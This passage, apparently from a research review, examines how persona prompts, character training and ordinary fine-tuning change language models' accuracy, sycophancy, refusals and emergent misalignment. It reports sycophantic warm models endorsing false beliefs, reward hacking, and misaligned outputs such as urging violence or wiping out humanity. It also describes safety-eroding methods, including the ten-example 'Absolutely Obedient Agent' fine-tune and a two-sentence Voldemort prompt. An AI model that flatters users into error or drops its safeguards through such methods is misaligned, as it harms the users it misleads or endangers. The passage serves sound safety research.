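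The persona "a good person" had little effect on toxicity in any of the four models, so the content of the persona matters. The effect on refusals was less consistent across models, with good, normal and bad personas all making Qwen and Ernie refuse less and DeepSeek refuse more. Where refusals differed significantly by the persona's gender, the models refused more often when playing women. The researchers suggest that training data associate women with caution, but they didn't test this.

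Newer models are not reliably fairer than older ones in the people they invent. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) analysed 120,000 characters made up by 12 models and ranked GPT-5 among the most biased and the older GPT-4 and GPT-4o among the least. In one persistent pattern, characters of a given sexual orientation clustered in certain occupations.

### Separating a persona from its wording

Any change to a prompt can change a model's answers, so a difference between two personas may have nothing to do with their identities. To account for this, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, tested 162 personas on seven models alongside 30 control prompts, which were "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it. Because the controls all mean the same thing, the spread of their scores estimates how much wording alone matters, and a difference between personas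 has to exceed that spread to count as an effect of identity.

Scores varied more across personas than across controls in every model and on every set of questions. The widest gap was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where GPT-3.5's best persona (an asexual person) scored 38.6 points above its worst (a person with a fascist ideology). With 162 personas and only 30 controls, the personas' best and worst scores would be further apart even by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. GPT-4's scores varied much less, with an average gap of 4.6 points across three tests.

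The controls also help in judging refusals. Gemma-7B refused 28.7% of prompts when assigned the persona "a black person" but 3.0% as "an african-american person". Because the two phrases overlap heavily in American usage, the difference looks like sensitivity to wording rather than a considered policy. Other differences were more systematic. "Black person" was the most refused racial persona in five of the seven models, and its average refusal rate was 9.0%, compared with 4.3% for the next highest, "white person".

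A persona can score better for bias while making more unfounded guesses about people. Luz de Araujo and Roth checked 18 personas on questions about their own group, such as a gay persona on questions about gay people. All 18 ranked better for bias and worse for accuracy on these questions than they did overall. The personas tended to name their own group when the right answer was "unknown", and did so more often where this contradicted the stereotype. In the bias score, errors that contradicted the stereotype partly cancelled errors that matched it, so the personas looked fairer.

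These comparisons used models from 2023 and early 2024, and the details may not carry over to other models. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how training changed the effects of 57 personal attributes in seven small open models. The pattern learned from one model added little to their predictions for another. Rewording the prompt also made earlier measurements less useful.

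### Warm models make more mistakes

False beliefs may be in character for a fascist persona, but a friendly persona doesn't require any. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 answers from real ChatGPT conversations with more empathy and validation but the same content, then trained the five models on the rewritten answers.

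The warm models made more errors than the originals on all four tests. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The researchers also added a sentence about the user's feelings or a wrong belief to the questions. The table gives the warm models' extra errors.

| Question | Extra errors (percentage points) |
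|---|---|
| Plain | 7.4 |
| User says they are sad | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's headline range of 10 to 30 points is well above the average increase of 7.4 points for plain questions, though even 7.4 points is large for models that started with error rates between 4% and 35%. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model agrees. In a medical example on the Oxford Internet Institute's page for the study (2026), most models asked whether coughing can prevent a heart attack call the idea a hoax, but a warm model may call coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

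To check whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect, the researchers trained Qwen, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. This is good evidence that the warm data caused the damage, rather than fine-tuning itself. The warm and cold training runs were matched less closely for GPT-4o than for the two open models, because the cold GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate than the warm one.

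The cold control does not rule out the possibility that GPT-4o softened some corrections when it made the answers warmer, so that the models learned from slightly less accurate text. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve the facts and compared 50 of the 3,667 rewritten answers with the originals, but that is a small sample.

A warm system prompt without training had a similar but weaker effect, which varied more between models and tests. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points on Qwen and 12 on Llama-70B. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, covered only those two models in its cold and prompt-only tests, and the *Nature* version added GPT-4o.

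The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a refusal test would have missed the problem. They also kept their scores in mathematics and, except for Llama-8B, on the MMLU knowledge test, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the errors. The larger effect when users stated a false belief looks like deference, which the competing objectives account would explain by saying that the demand to be agreeable outweighed the demand to be accurate. But errors also rose on plain questions, where there was no belief to defer to. The tests measured only answers, so they can't show whether a warm model still represented the truth internally.

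### What a truth probe measures

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for that internal difference in models playing historical characters. They used truth probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. A probe learns a direction that separates 800 true statements from 800 false ones, and then scores a new statement by where it falls along that direction. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one at 1:

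score = (raw score − mean for false) / (mean for true − mean for false)

If the two means are −2 and 4, a statement with a raw score of −0.5 gets 1.5 / 6 = 0.25. If training raises the raw score to 1, the statement gets 0.5, so the "lift" is 0.25.

The 15 personas were ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people of a period. For each persona, the researchers wrote claims now known to be false that the person would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. They matched these with false claims on the same topics that the person would have rejected, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both kinds of claim are false, so a difference in how a model responds to them is related to the persona.

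They also tested the models' behaviour in two ways. In one, they presented a false claim as something the model had said, told it that many experts disagree, and checked whether it stood by the claim. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training.

| Training | Lift in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
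|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Role-play fine-tuning changed little beyond what the model said. Persona prompts and examples of a character's biography also left the truth scores nearly unchanged. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the fine-tuned model, playing Darwin, says that the aether fills all of space. When the user objects, it admits that it is no physicist and withdraws the claim, still in Darwin's voice. A model with emergent misalignment, by contrast, repeated its claim that Pol Pot's emptying of the cities was a reasonable logistical decision.

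Character training fell between the two on the truth score. On Llama, it also lowered the scores of modern truths that the character would have rejected, and the trained model denied modern truths 37.5 points more often than the original. The effect was less clear on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. The paper gives 0.124 both as the lift on Llama and as the gap between the two kinds of false claim at a middle layer, where its standard probe failed on chat-formatted text, so the exact size of the lift is uncertain. At a later layer the gap was 0.201, and it was positive for all 15 personas.

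The lift of 0.28 for emergent misalignment isn't fully comparable with the persona figures. It covers the two kinds of statement that moved most, denials of atrocities and endorsements of the people who committed them. Scores for neutral topics hardly moved. The persona figures are averages over everything the character would have believed, most of it morally harmless. Even so, a character model trained with the same recipe on the same amount of data moved less than the misaligned one, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference.

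A truth probe can show that a model's activations for a claim have moved closer to its activations for known truths, but not that the model believes the claim, because the probe's direction may partly track how plausible or familiar a statement sounds. In this study, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after role-play fine-tuning, only 0.05 higher than before, so they must have started at about 0.38. The original model presumably didn't believe in the aether to that degree. Old scientific errors sound more sensible than ordinary false statements, and the probe seems to respond to that difference.

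The probe score also predicted which claims a persona would defend, but only weakly (r = 0.21), so the behavioural results are important supporting evidence. A model that asserts a falsehood, drops it when challenged and mostly doesn't reason from it is probably only playing a part. A model that defends the falsehood and reasons from it can pass it on to users who never asked for a character's opinion.

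### When a biased portrayal is accurate

One could dismiss many of these findings on the grounds that a model playing a bigot should sound like one. A novelist may need convincing prejudice in a villain's dialogue, and a history teacher may want a model playing Darwin to be wrong about the aether. These users chose the character, know that the statements are the character's and can ask the model to stop. The results for role-play fine-tuning suggest that the falsehoods mostly stay within the role in such cases. The same reasoning can justify refusing more often for some characters than for others. Luz de Araujo and Roth call the higher refusal rates for fascist personas "arguably a feature not a bug".

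Accurate portrayal is a defence only when the identity implies the behaviour. A physical disability doesn't make a person unable to answer questions about world history, yet GPT-3.5's accuracy on them fell by 64% when it took on a physically disabled persona. It was portraying a stereotype of a disabled person, and doing so accurately is no excuse. The defence also fails for warm models, since a kind person can say that the Earth is round.

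Even a portrayal of a prejudiced person can be inaccurate. In the human ratings Luz de Araujo and Roth used, people with more racist beliefs found tweets attacking Black people less offensive and tweets written in African-American English more offensive. Most of the models' personas reproduced the greater tolerance of insults but not the greater offence at African-American English. It is also unclear how accurately models portray the past. In *Contextual StereoSet* (2026), placing a scene in 1990 increased stereotyping in every model tested, including Grok 4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of that increase may be faithful to the period, but the test doesn't measure whether people in 1990 really thought that way.

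Accuracy matters most when people use personas as stand-ins for real groups, such as to test a survey. Zhou and colleagues compared models' answers with human surveys and found that the model whose answers changed more with the persona sometimes matched real people worse. Adjusting how confident the answers were removed most of this gap, but the models still ranked some groups in the wrong order. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), a model with a right-wing persona labelled a passage from a hate-speech dataset "Normal", while a different persona led to a different label. A company that used such labels to moderate posts would be relying on the model's guess about right-wing people rather than on answers from them.

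## Is safety lost to the character or to fine-tuning itself?

A chat model fine-tuned to talk like a film villain often refuses fewer harmful requests than before. The character may cause this, but so may the fine-tuning itself, because further training on maths problems or everyday questions can also weaken refusals. To separate the two effects, researchers need to compare models trained on different characters, and to compare those models with ones trained on the same amount of ordinary data. They have made the first comparison on a large scale, but the second is mostly missing.

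### An obedient agent and two ordinary datasets

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on data that gave the model a new identity and on ordinary data. For the first kind, they wrote ten short conversations that presented the model as AOA, an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". In some the model stated its new identity, and in others it gave a fixed opening that announced its obedience, then carried out a harmless request, such as writing something funny about cats. None of the conversations contained anything toxic, and the moderation tools they tried flagged none of them. For ordinary data, they used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of instructions and answers.

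GPT-4 then rated the answers to 330 harmful instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst rating, before and after training.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ten AOA examples, ten passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, one pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, one pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Both figures in the first row were measured with the AOA system prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the rise. The other two rows show that a model can lose safety without any character in the fine-tuning data.

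Ten examples of a new identity did far more damage to safety than thousands of ordinary answers, but the identity may not explain the difference, because the two setups also differed in other ways. The AOA models trained on their data ten times instead of once, and the test requests addressed them by name and told them to execute the instruction. AOA's personality consists entirely of obedience, and its data teach the model to open with an eager phrase. If safety training mainly protects the first few tokens of a response, that phrase should do damage whatever the character. The study did not include a second identity, such as a cautious librarian, trained on ten examples of the same form.

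### Which harmless data does damage

Ordinary data did much less harm in a recent test. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning three small Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 Alpaca examples, then having a judge model rate their answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5. On the AdvBench requests, the averages after fine-tuning were between 1.00 and 1.13. A dataset labelled AOA, presumably modelled on the obedient agent, gave averages of 1.00 to 1.26. This isn't an exact repeat of the 2023 experiment, which used ten examples, because a safety filter flagged 5% of the AOA dataset, so it must contain more than ten.

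The damaging data consisted of harmless requests that the model initially tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. Training on these raised the averages to between 2.08 and 2.82. Wang and colleagues think the model learns to answer requests it used to refuse, and that this habit carries over to requests it should still refuse. The carry-over was large only if the model couldn't recognise the training requests by a simple surface feature. If it could, it apparently learned to make an exception only for requests with that feature and kept refusing the others.

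A closer comparison paired 100 harmless answers with four versions of the matching requests. The original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four versions. After training, the harm ratings were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, in the same order. Each rating comes from a single training run, so the middle two may not really differ, but the trend towards higher harm ratings at higher refusal rates is clear enough.

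If this is right, the erosion account is too broad. Fine-tuning would reduce safety mainly when it trains the model against refusing, and much less when it trains the model on requests it would already have complied with.

Other experiments still find large safety losses from ordinary data. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca. With every combination of model and dataset, the trained model complied with substantially more of 440 harmful requests than before. They used far more data than Wang and colleagues, and one much smaller model, which may account for the difference. The paper also calls both models instruction-tuned, but links to the versions released without instruction tuning. If the team used those versions, there was little safety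 training to erode, and some of the rise in compliance came from the models learning to answer questions.

Their most useful experiment kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones Llama had written itself. Training on these did far less damage to safety, and one pass over the Dolly questions even improved it. So the main cause is the content or format of the answers, not the mechanics of fine-tuning. A defender of the erosion account could reply that a model has little to learn from its own answers, so its weights presumably change little. On that view, the damage grows with how much the training data differ from the model's usual output, and dialogue in the voice of a wizard or a murderer must differ a lot.

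Fraser and colleagues also repeated each training run five times with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama models that differed only in their seed complied with between 73% and 82% of the harmful requests. A gap of a few percentage points between two characters, each trained once, is therefore very weak evidence that the characters differ in safety.

Tests can miss a loss of safety entirely. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on 8,000 harmless persuasion dialogues, none of which contained a refusal, and then played a bargaining game. By its second turn it had conceded $49.71 on average, compared with $3.50 for the original model. No request in the game was prohibited, so a test with harmful requests would have missed this change. The effects of the character and of fine-tuning itself are still hard to separate, because persuasion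 dialogues may also teach a model to be the kind of person who gives in.

### Ninety-five characters

In the largest experiment on trained roles, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3-8B on each of 95 characters. The data came from RoleBench, a public collection that mixes general questions answered in character with questions about the character's life. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 98.46% of the 520 requests in AdvBench. The 95 fine-tuned models refused 74.78% on average, a fall of 23.7 percentage points.

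The average hides an enormous spread. Zhao and colleagues charted ten characters, of whom they considered four mostly good, four mostly bad and two hard to classify, and they discuss four by name:

| Character | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Queen Catherine | 94.0% |
| Stephen Hawking | 88.9% |
| Gaston, from *Beauty and the Beast* | 44.7% |
| Freddy Krueger | 23.5% |

The ten models refused 76.4% of AdvBench requests on average, so together they lost about 10 × (98.5 − 76.4) = 221 points. Freddy Krueger and Gaston account for 75 + 54 = 129 of those points, more than half. The other eight lost about 11 points each on average. (The chart doesn't name its test, but the two villains account for more than half of the loss on each of the three tests it could be.)

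This is good evidence that the character data affect safety. The starting model and training recipe were the same, but Queen Catherine and Freddy Krueger differ by 70 points, many times the variation between random seeds in Fraser and colleagues' runs. Safety erosion that happens regardless of the data's content can't explain a gap that large. But the five-point gap between Queen Catherine and Hawking could easily be chance.

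The experiment can't show how much of the average safety loss comes from the characters. Even the models trained on Queen Catherine and Hawking refused less than the original. Fine-tuning on any data might lower refusal rates by five or ten points, or these models might refuse less because they no longer play the Assistant. Training on a dataset of the same size and format, with the same questions answered in a plain assistant's voice, would help separate the two explanations, but Zhao and colleagues did not do this.

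The gap between heroes and villains may also have a cause that has little to do with personality. Questions about Freddy Krueger's life are presumably often about murder, and the original model may have hedged on or refused some of them. Training on in-character answers would then replace refusals with compliance, which is the condition that Wang and colleagues found harmful. Counting how many of each character's training questions the original model refuses would help test this explanation, but Zhao and colleagues don't report that count.

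They do give a rougher measure, used in SaRFT, a training method meant to limit the loss. A training example counts as suspect if a system prompt with unsafe instructions makes it more likely than a plain role prompt does. About 40% of the examples for Freddy Krueger and 41% for Gaston were suspect, compared with 27% for Queen Catherine and 20% for Hawking. The measure separates the villains from the other two but gets the order wrong within each pair. Gaston had slightly more suspect data than Freddy Krueger but refused almost twice as often, and Queen Catherine had more than Hawking but refused slightly more often. The unsafe prompt also describes a disrespectful and dishonest role, so the measure partly reflects personality.

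The villains' low refusal rates probably overstate the harm, because GPT-4o checked only whether an answer explicitly rejected the question. When someone asked the Gaston model what would happen if they gave their mother bleach to drink, it laughed and boasted that no one drinks like Gaston. The answer is terrible and isn't a refusal, but it gives no instructions for poisoning anyone. The Hawking model, asked about making bullets for a printed gun, soberly discussed suitable materials. A flamboyant character has more ways to avoid a plain "no" without helping, so some of the 70-point gap may be a difference in manner. Rating the answers for harmfulness would have shown how much.

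### The same characters on other models

Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on the ten characters. The first column below is an average over three sets of harmful requests, and the second is an average over five jailbreaks. The third is the jailbreak average without the cipher attack, which sends requests in encoded form.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks refused | Without the cipher attack |
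|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1% → 73.0% | 78.8% → 46.1% | 79.8% → 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% → 81.3% | 45.6% → 47.3% | 57.0% → 54.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% → 91.4% | 30.4% → 35.9% | 31.8% → 23.1% |

Resistance to jailbreaks fell steeply in Llama but rose slightly in Qwen and Gemma. Without the cipher attack, which uses encoded requests, resistance fell in all three models, though by less than three points in Qwen. Gemma's refusals of encoded requests rose from 25.0% to 77.5%, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that role-play training had made the models worse at decoding the text. If so, the extra refusals don't show that the models became better at recognising harmful requests.

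These figures come from training all of a model's weights. With LoRA, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell about half as much, to 83.3%, but Gemma's fell further than it had with full training, to 85.7%. Gemma's average resistance to the five jailbreaks also dropped, to 26.0%. This pattern doesn't follow from either account. The characters were identical throughout, so the amount of safety lost evidently also depends on the original model and the training settings.

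Role-play fine-tuning can even raise safety scores. In the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on adversarial dialogues rose from 42.5 to 73.5 after fine-tuning on role-play data, and its score on political dialogues rose from 82.0 to 97.7. The developers attribute the gains to training data that taught the model to refuse in high-risk conversations. The same training badly damaged the model's abilities as a general agent. Fine-tuning can therefore change a model a great deal and still make it refuse more often, if the characters in the data refuse.

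### What the training rewards

The data may be harmless and the method may still matter. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six training objectives on the same questions about maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity, with no character in any of them. Standard supervised fine-tuning simply makes the example answer more probable. One alternative adds a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

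loss = task loss + λ × D(new model ‖ original model)

Here D, the KL divergence, measures how far the new model's output probabilities are from the old ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper's formula has a minus sign, which would reward drift and is presumably a misprint.) Another, called ORPO, shows the model a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

loss = supervised loss − λ log σ(log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻))

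The function σ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1. The second term shrinks as the model comes to favour the preferred answer.

With 50,000 tokens of training data or fewer, the choice of training method made little difference to how often jailbreaks succeeded. With several hundred thousand tokens of maths, models trained with supervised fine-tuning were the most vulnerable and those trained with ORPO the least. At 800,000 tokens, the attack success rate for ORPO was 8.7%. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts so that the model doesn't learn the behaviour as a default. Models trained this way had an attack success rate of 9.3% and solved more of the maths problems than those trained with ORPO (73.5% against 60.0%).

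The results are much less clear when averaged over all amounts of data. On maths, jailbreaks succeeded 8.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 11.5% with the drift penalty, the opposite of what the paper's summary suggests. On the other three subjects, the margins of error overlap for all six objectives. ORPO also had an advantage over supervised fine-tuning because its rejected answers included unsafe ones, which trained the model to avoid them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also learns from pairs of answers, had the same safety training and did badly, so that training alone isn't enough.

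The personality results bear more directly on the two accounts. Long supervised training on maths made Llama-3.1-8B agree more often with statements typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The maths data portrayed no personality, so erosion of safety by fine-tuning and a change of character may sometimes be the same event. But inoculation prompting protected the model against jailbreaks even though its agreement with those statements rose about as much as under supervised fine-tuning. If a darker character weakened refusals, the model should also have become easier to jailbreak. However, questionnaires are a poor guide to a model's conduct, so the character behind the answers may have changed less than the scores.

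### Must character training cost safety?

In the experiments so far, models became less safe as a side effect of being taught a role or a skill. Character training could in principle make refusal part of the assistant's new default character.

Maiya and colleagues applied their open two-stage method to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The first stage uses DPO to train a model to prefer a teacher's in-character answers to its own. The second trains it on 10,000 of its own reflections and 2,000 of its conversations with itself.

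One experiment tested whether the new character was more than an act by trying to break it. Each model received 500 ordinary prompts, followed by one of eight instructions to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier then predicted which of the eleven characters had written each answer. Models with the character only in a system prompt often slipped back into the voice of a generic assistant. Steered models did better but not reliably, and character-trained models kept their character best on average.

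In a second test, the original model wrote the first answer in its usual helpful tone, and the trained model continued after the user said "Tell me more". The table shows the classifier's score, where 1 is perfect.

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Both tests measure whether the character persists, not whether the model is safe. A malicious character that nobody could talk out of its role would score very well. Apart from the question about buying steroids, the main evaluation includes no harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the loving character refuses as often as the original assistant did.

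Maiya and colleagues report that only the malicious character notably lowered scores on general ability tests. But on one of those tests, TruthfulQA, Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character and to 47.9% with one devoted to human flourishing, though its general knowledge score didn't fall. This may be peculiar to Qwen, since the loving character barely lowered Llama's TruthfulQA score and raised Gemma's. Still, Qwen's pattern resembles the effect of training models to sound warm.

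Later work has tested the method under more strain. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* looks at the released models in settings that don't resemble a chat, such as agentic tasks, where the trained character may not hold up as well. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a character whose rules included avoiding harm, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Halfway through this training, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the model without the character. By the end there was little difference, so the character delayed the loss of refusals but didn't prevent it.

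*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) offers the best sign that personality training can itself add safety. The researchers trained a model to agree or disagree with statements from a personality questionnaire, using adversarial training, which makes the task deliberately harder in order to produce more robust behaviour. The model became safer even though none of the statements concerned harmful requests. The system prompt included one line telling the model how to refuse, but the benefit remained when the researchers retrained without it. The character account predicts this result, though adversarial training might make a model more robust whatever the subject. Repeating the procedure with statements about geography would be a good check. More directly, *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) fine-tunes an explicitly safe role into the model as a defence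 against jailbreaks.

A pleasant character isn't enough to keep a fine-tuned model safe. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models largely kept refusing harmful requests, but *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) quotes a model trained for generic warmth that sympathetically helped with a question about torture.

### Two sentences of Voldemort

If a prompt can do as much damage as fine-tuning, changed weights are not necessary for the damage. Berczi, Kim and colleagues compared the two directly in *Personascope* (2026), a set of 30 tests for models that have taken on a persona. Their depth score measures how firmly the model claims to be the character, including when someone asks it to step out of the role. Their value drift score measures how far its conduct moves toward harm, mainly through refusals and answers to moral questions. Both usually run from 0 to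 1. They turned GPT-4.1 into Voldemort in several ways:

| Method | Depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, active only with a special tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Prompt: "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Two-sentence prompt to speak and answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All of these models said they were Voldemort, but they responded differently when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists. The model with examples in its prompt refused. The plain fine-tuned model suggested finding compromising material about the journalists, and the one with the longer prompt recommended, in a grand style that suited the character, turning the public against them.

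The longer prompt scored higher than plain fine-tuning on both measures without changing any weights, so erosion can't be the only cause of this kind of harm. When the prompt gave only the name, the model took on the Voldemort character strongly but drifted fairly little. It drifted over three times as far when the prompt also told it to answer everything in character, the kind of added demand that the competing objectives account emphasises.

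Models could also leave the Assistant identity behind and stay safe. Marie Curie, the harmless control, reached a high depth score with almost no drift. So did Spiral, a mystical persona that some GPT-4o users had encountered, which refused all 40 harmful requests. These cases suggest that a character's values affect safety more than its distance from the Assistant does. But Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned only Voldemort and Stalin. Without a fine-tuned Curie for comparison, we can't tell whether the drift of 0.41 after plain fine-tuning came from Voldemort's values or from the fine-tuning itself.

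The result also depends on the model. With the Voldemort system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a depth of only 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama-3.3-70B. Haiku rarely refused to say who it was and mostly kept answering as the assistant. The researchers suspect that Anthropic's character training makes the model resist other personas. If so, character training protects safety in at least one product, though nobody outside Anthropic can separate its effect from that of the rest of the safety training.

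Most scores rest on eight samples per question, and wording had a large effect on some of them. When the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones, one score fell from 0.80 to 0.00, and they now use the open versions. The main Voldemort comparison is more reliable, with 32 samples, several rewordings of the prompt and a second judge model that gave the same ranking, but it still uses only one run of each kind of fine-tuning. In one example, the prompted Voldemort refused a question about dangerous chemicals early in a conversation and gave advice on suppressing the press six turns later. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the requests differ and the second may be easier to get an answer to.

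A commenter on *Personascope* doubted that a prompt could instil a persona as deeply as fine-tuning. Maiya and colleagues had found prompted characters much easier to break than trained ones, and the commenter wondered whether a 70-billion-parameter model is better at following a system prompt than one with 8 billion. That is plausible, since Maiya and colleagues' largest model had 8 billion. The studies also differed in their training and measures. Maiya and colleagues trained in two stages and used thousands of texts the model had written itself, whereas *Personascope* used a plain fine-tune, which is easier for a prompt to match. Maiya and colleagues also used a classifier to detect a character's manner in answers to ordinary questions, while the depth score is based on asking the model who it is.

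Berczi has since said that early experiments suggest prompted and fine-tuned personas differ in kind. A persona from examples in the prompt seems mostly role-play, while one from fine-tuning seems closer to something the model has adopted as its own. That would fit Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that character training moved a model's internal truth scores more than prompts did, although their role-play fine-tuning hardly moved them either.

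## How far does narrow fine-tuning spread to other domains?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behaviour from one narrow task to unrelated prompts. *Nature* published a later version of their paper in January 2026 under the title *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplies code with a security flaw and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, what it thinks of gender roles and what it would wish for. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30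 for alignment, so garbled text didn't count.

On the eight main questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst answers, in which the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for wiping out humanity.

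*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the result replicated on GPT-4o, where misalignment rose on all six tests. The largest increases were in deception (23.1 percentage points) and falsehoods on TruthfulQA (19.5 points). Insecure code has a much weaker effect on open models. Dickson (*The Devil in the Details*, 2025) trained nine of them and found misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% before training.

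### The same code for a security class

The experiment had two main controls. GPT-4o did not become misaligned when it was trained on secure code, or when it was trained on the same insecure code but the user's request said the code was for a security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment.

According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the security-class models still learned the task, writing insecure code about as often as the models trained on the original data. A small fraction of their answers were also misaligned when the system prompt said the user was teaching a cybersecurity class. The original model showed no misalignment with that prompt, which doesn't ask for anything harmful.

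*Conditional misalignment* (2026) measured this in models trained on the security-class data. They gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 0.6% of the time, and 7.3% when the prompt contained an educational cue. With the cue, the rate for the question about ruling the world was 25.2%. Claude had written the code these models were trained on. When GPT-4.1 was trained on code it had written itself, the rate with the cue was only 0.05%. The near-zero result in the original control was therefore partly due to test questions that didn't resemble the training data.

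### Misaligned without being compliant

Betley and colleagues also compared the insecure-code model with a version of GPT-4o trained to comply with harmful requests. The compliant model accepted far more harmful requests than the insecure-code model, which still refused most of them. But the insecure-code model gave more misaligned answers to the open questions.

The model fine-tuned on insecure code refused more harmful requests than the compliant model but produced more unprompted harm. This is the clearest evidence that emergent misalignment and lost refusals are separate failures. If training on insecure code had only weakened refusals, the compliant model should have done at least as badly on both tests. A refusal test alone would have misidentified which model was more prone to unprompted harm.

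### What kinds of data have the effect

Domingues and colleagues collected 41 datasets that researchers have reported to cause emergent misalignment. They include bad medical, legal and financial advice, and examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Reward hacking has caused emergent misalignment both in small constructed tasks and when a production system was trained with reinforcement learning.

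The table gives some of the published rates. All the experiments used questions from Betley and colleagues, but their training settings and judges differed.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | about 20% |
| Insecure code | Eight open models, average | 0% |
| Wrong financial advice | Eight open models, average | 18% |
| Sycophantic answers | Eight open models, average | 17% |
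| Made-up facts | Eight open models, average | 8% |
| Wrong maths | Eight open models, average | 0% |
| Wrong maths, worst errors | Qwen3.6-27B | over 60% |
| Unpopular tastes in art and music | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9% |
| Correct answers that mention excrement | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% |

The last two rows come from Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), who tested in *Position* whether training data has to be harmful to have this effect. Neither dataset contains anything harmful, and the one about excrement has only 200 examples, but both rates are higher than the 4.0% that another team reported for insecure code on an open model. A rate of around 5% is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything malicious from its training data.

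Language models wrote most of these datasets, and a model's text can pass on its hidden traits to models trained on it. To avoid this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site. They fine-tuned some models on the highest-voted answer to each question and others on the lowest-voted. Both groups became broadly misaligned, especially the models trained on the lowest-voted answers.

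### Harmless answers that the model disbelieves

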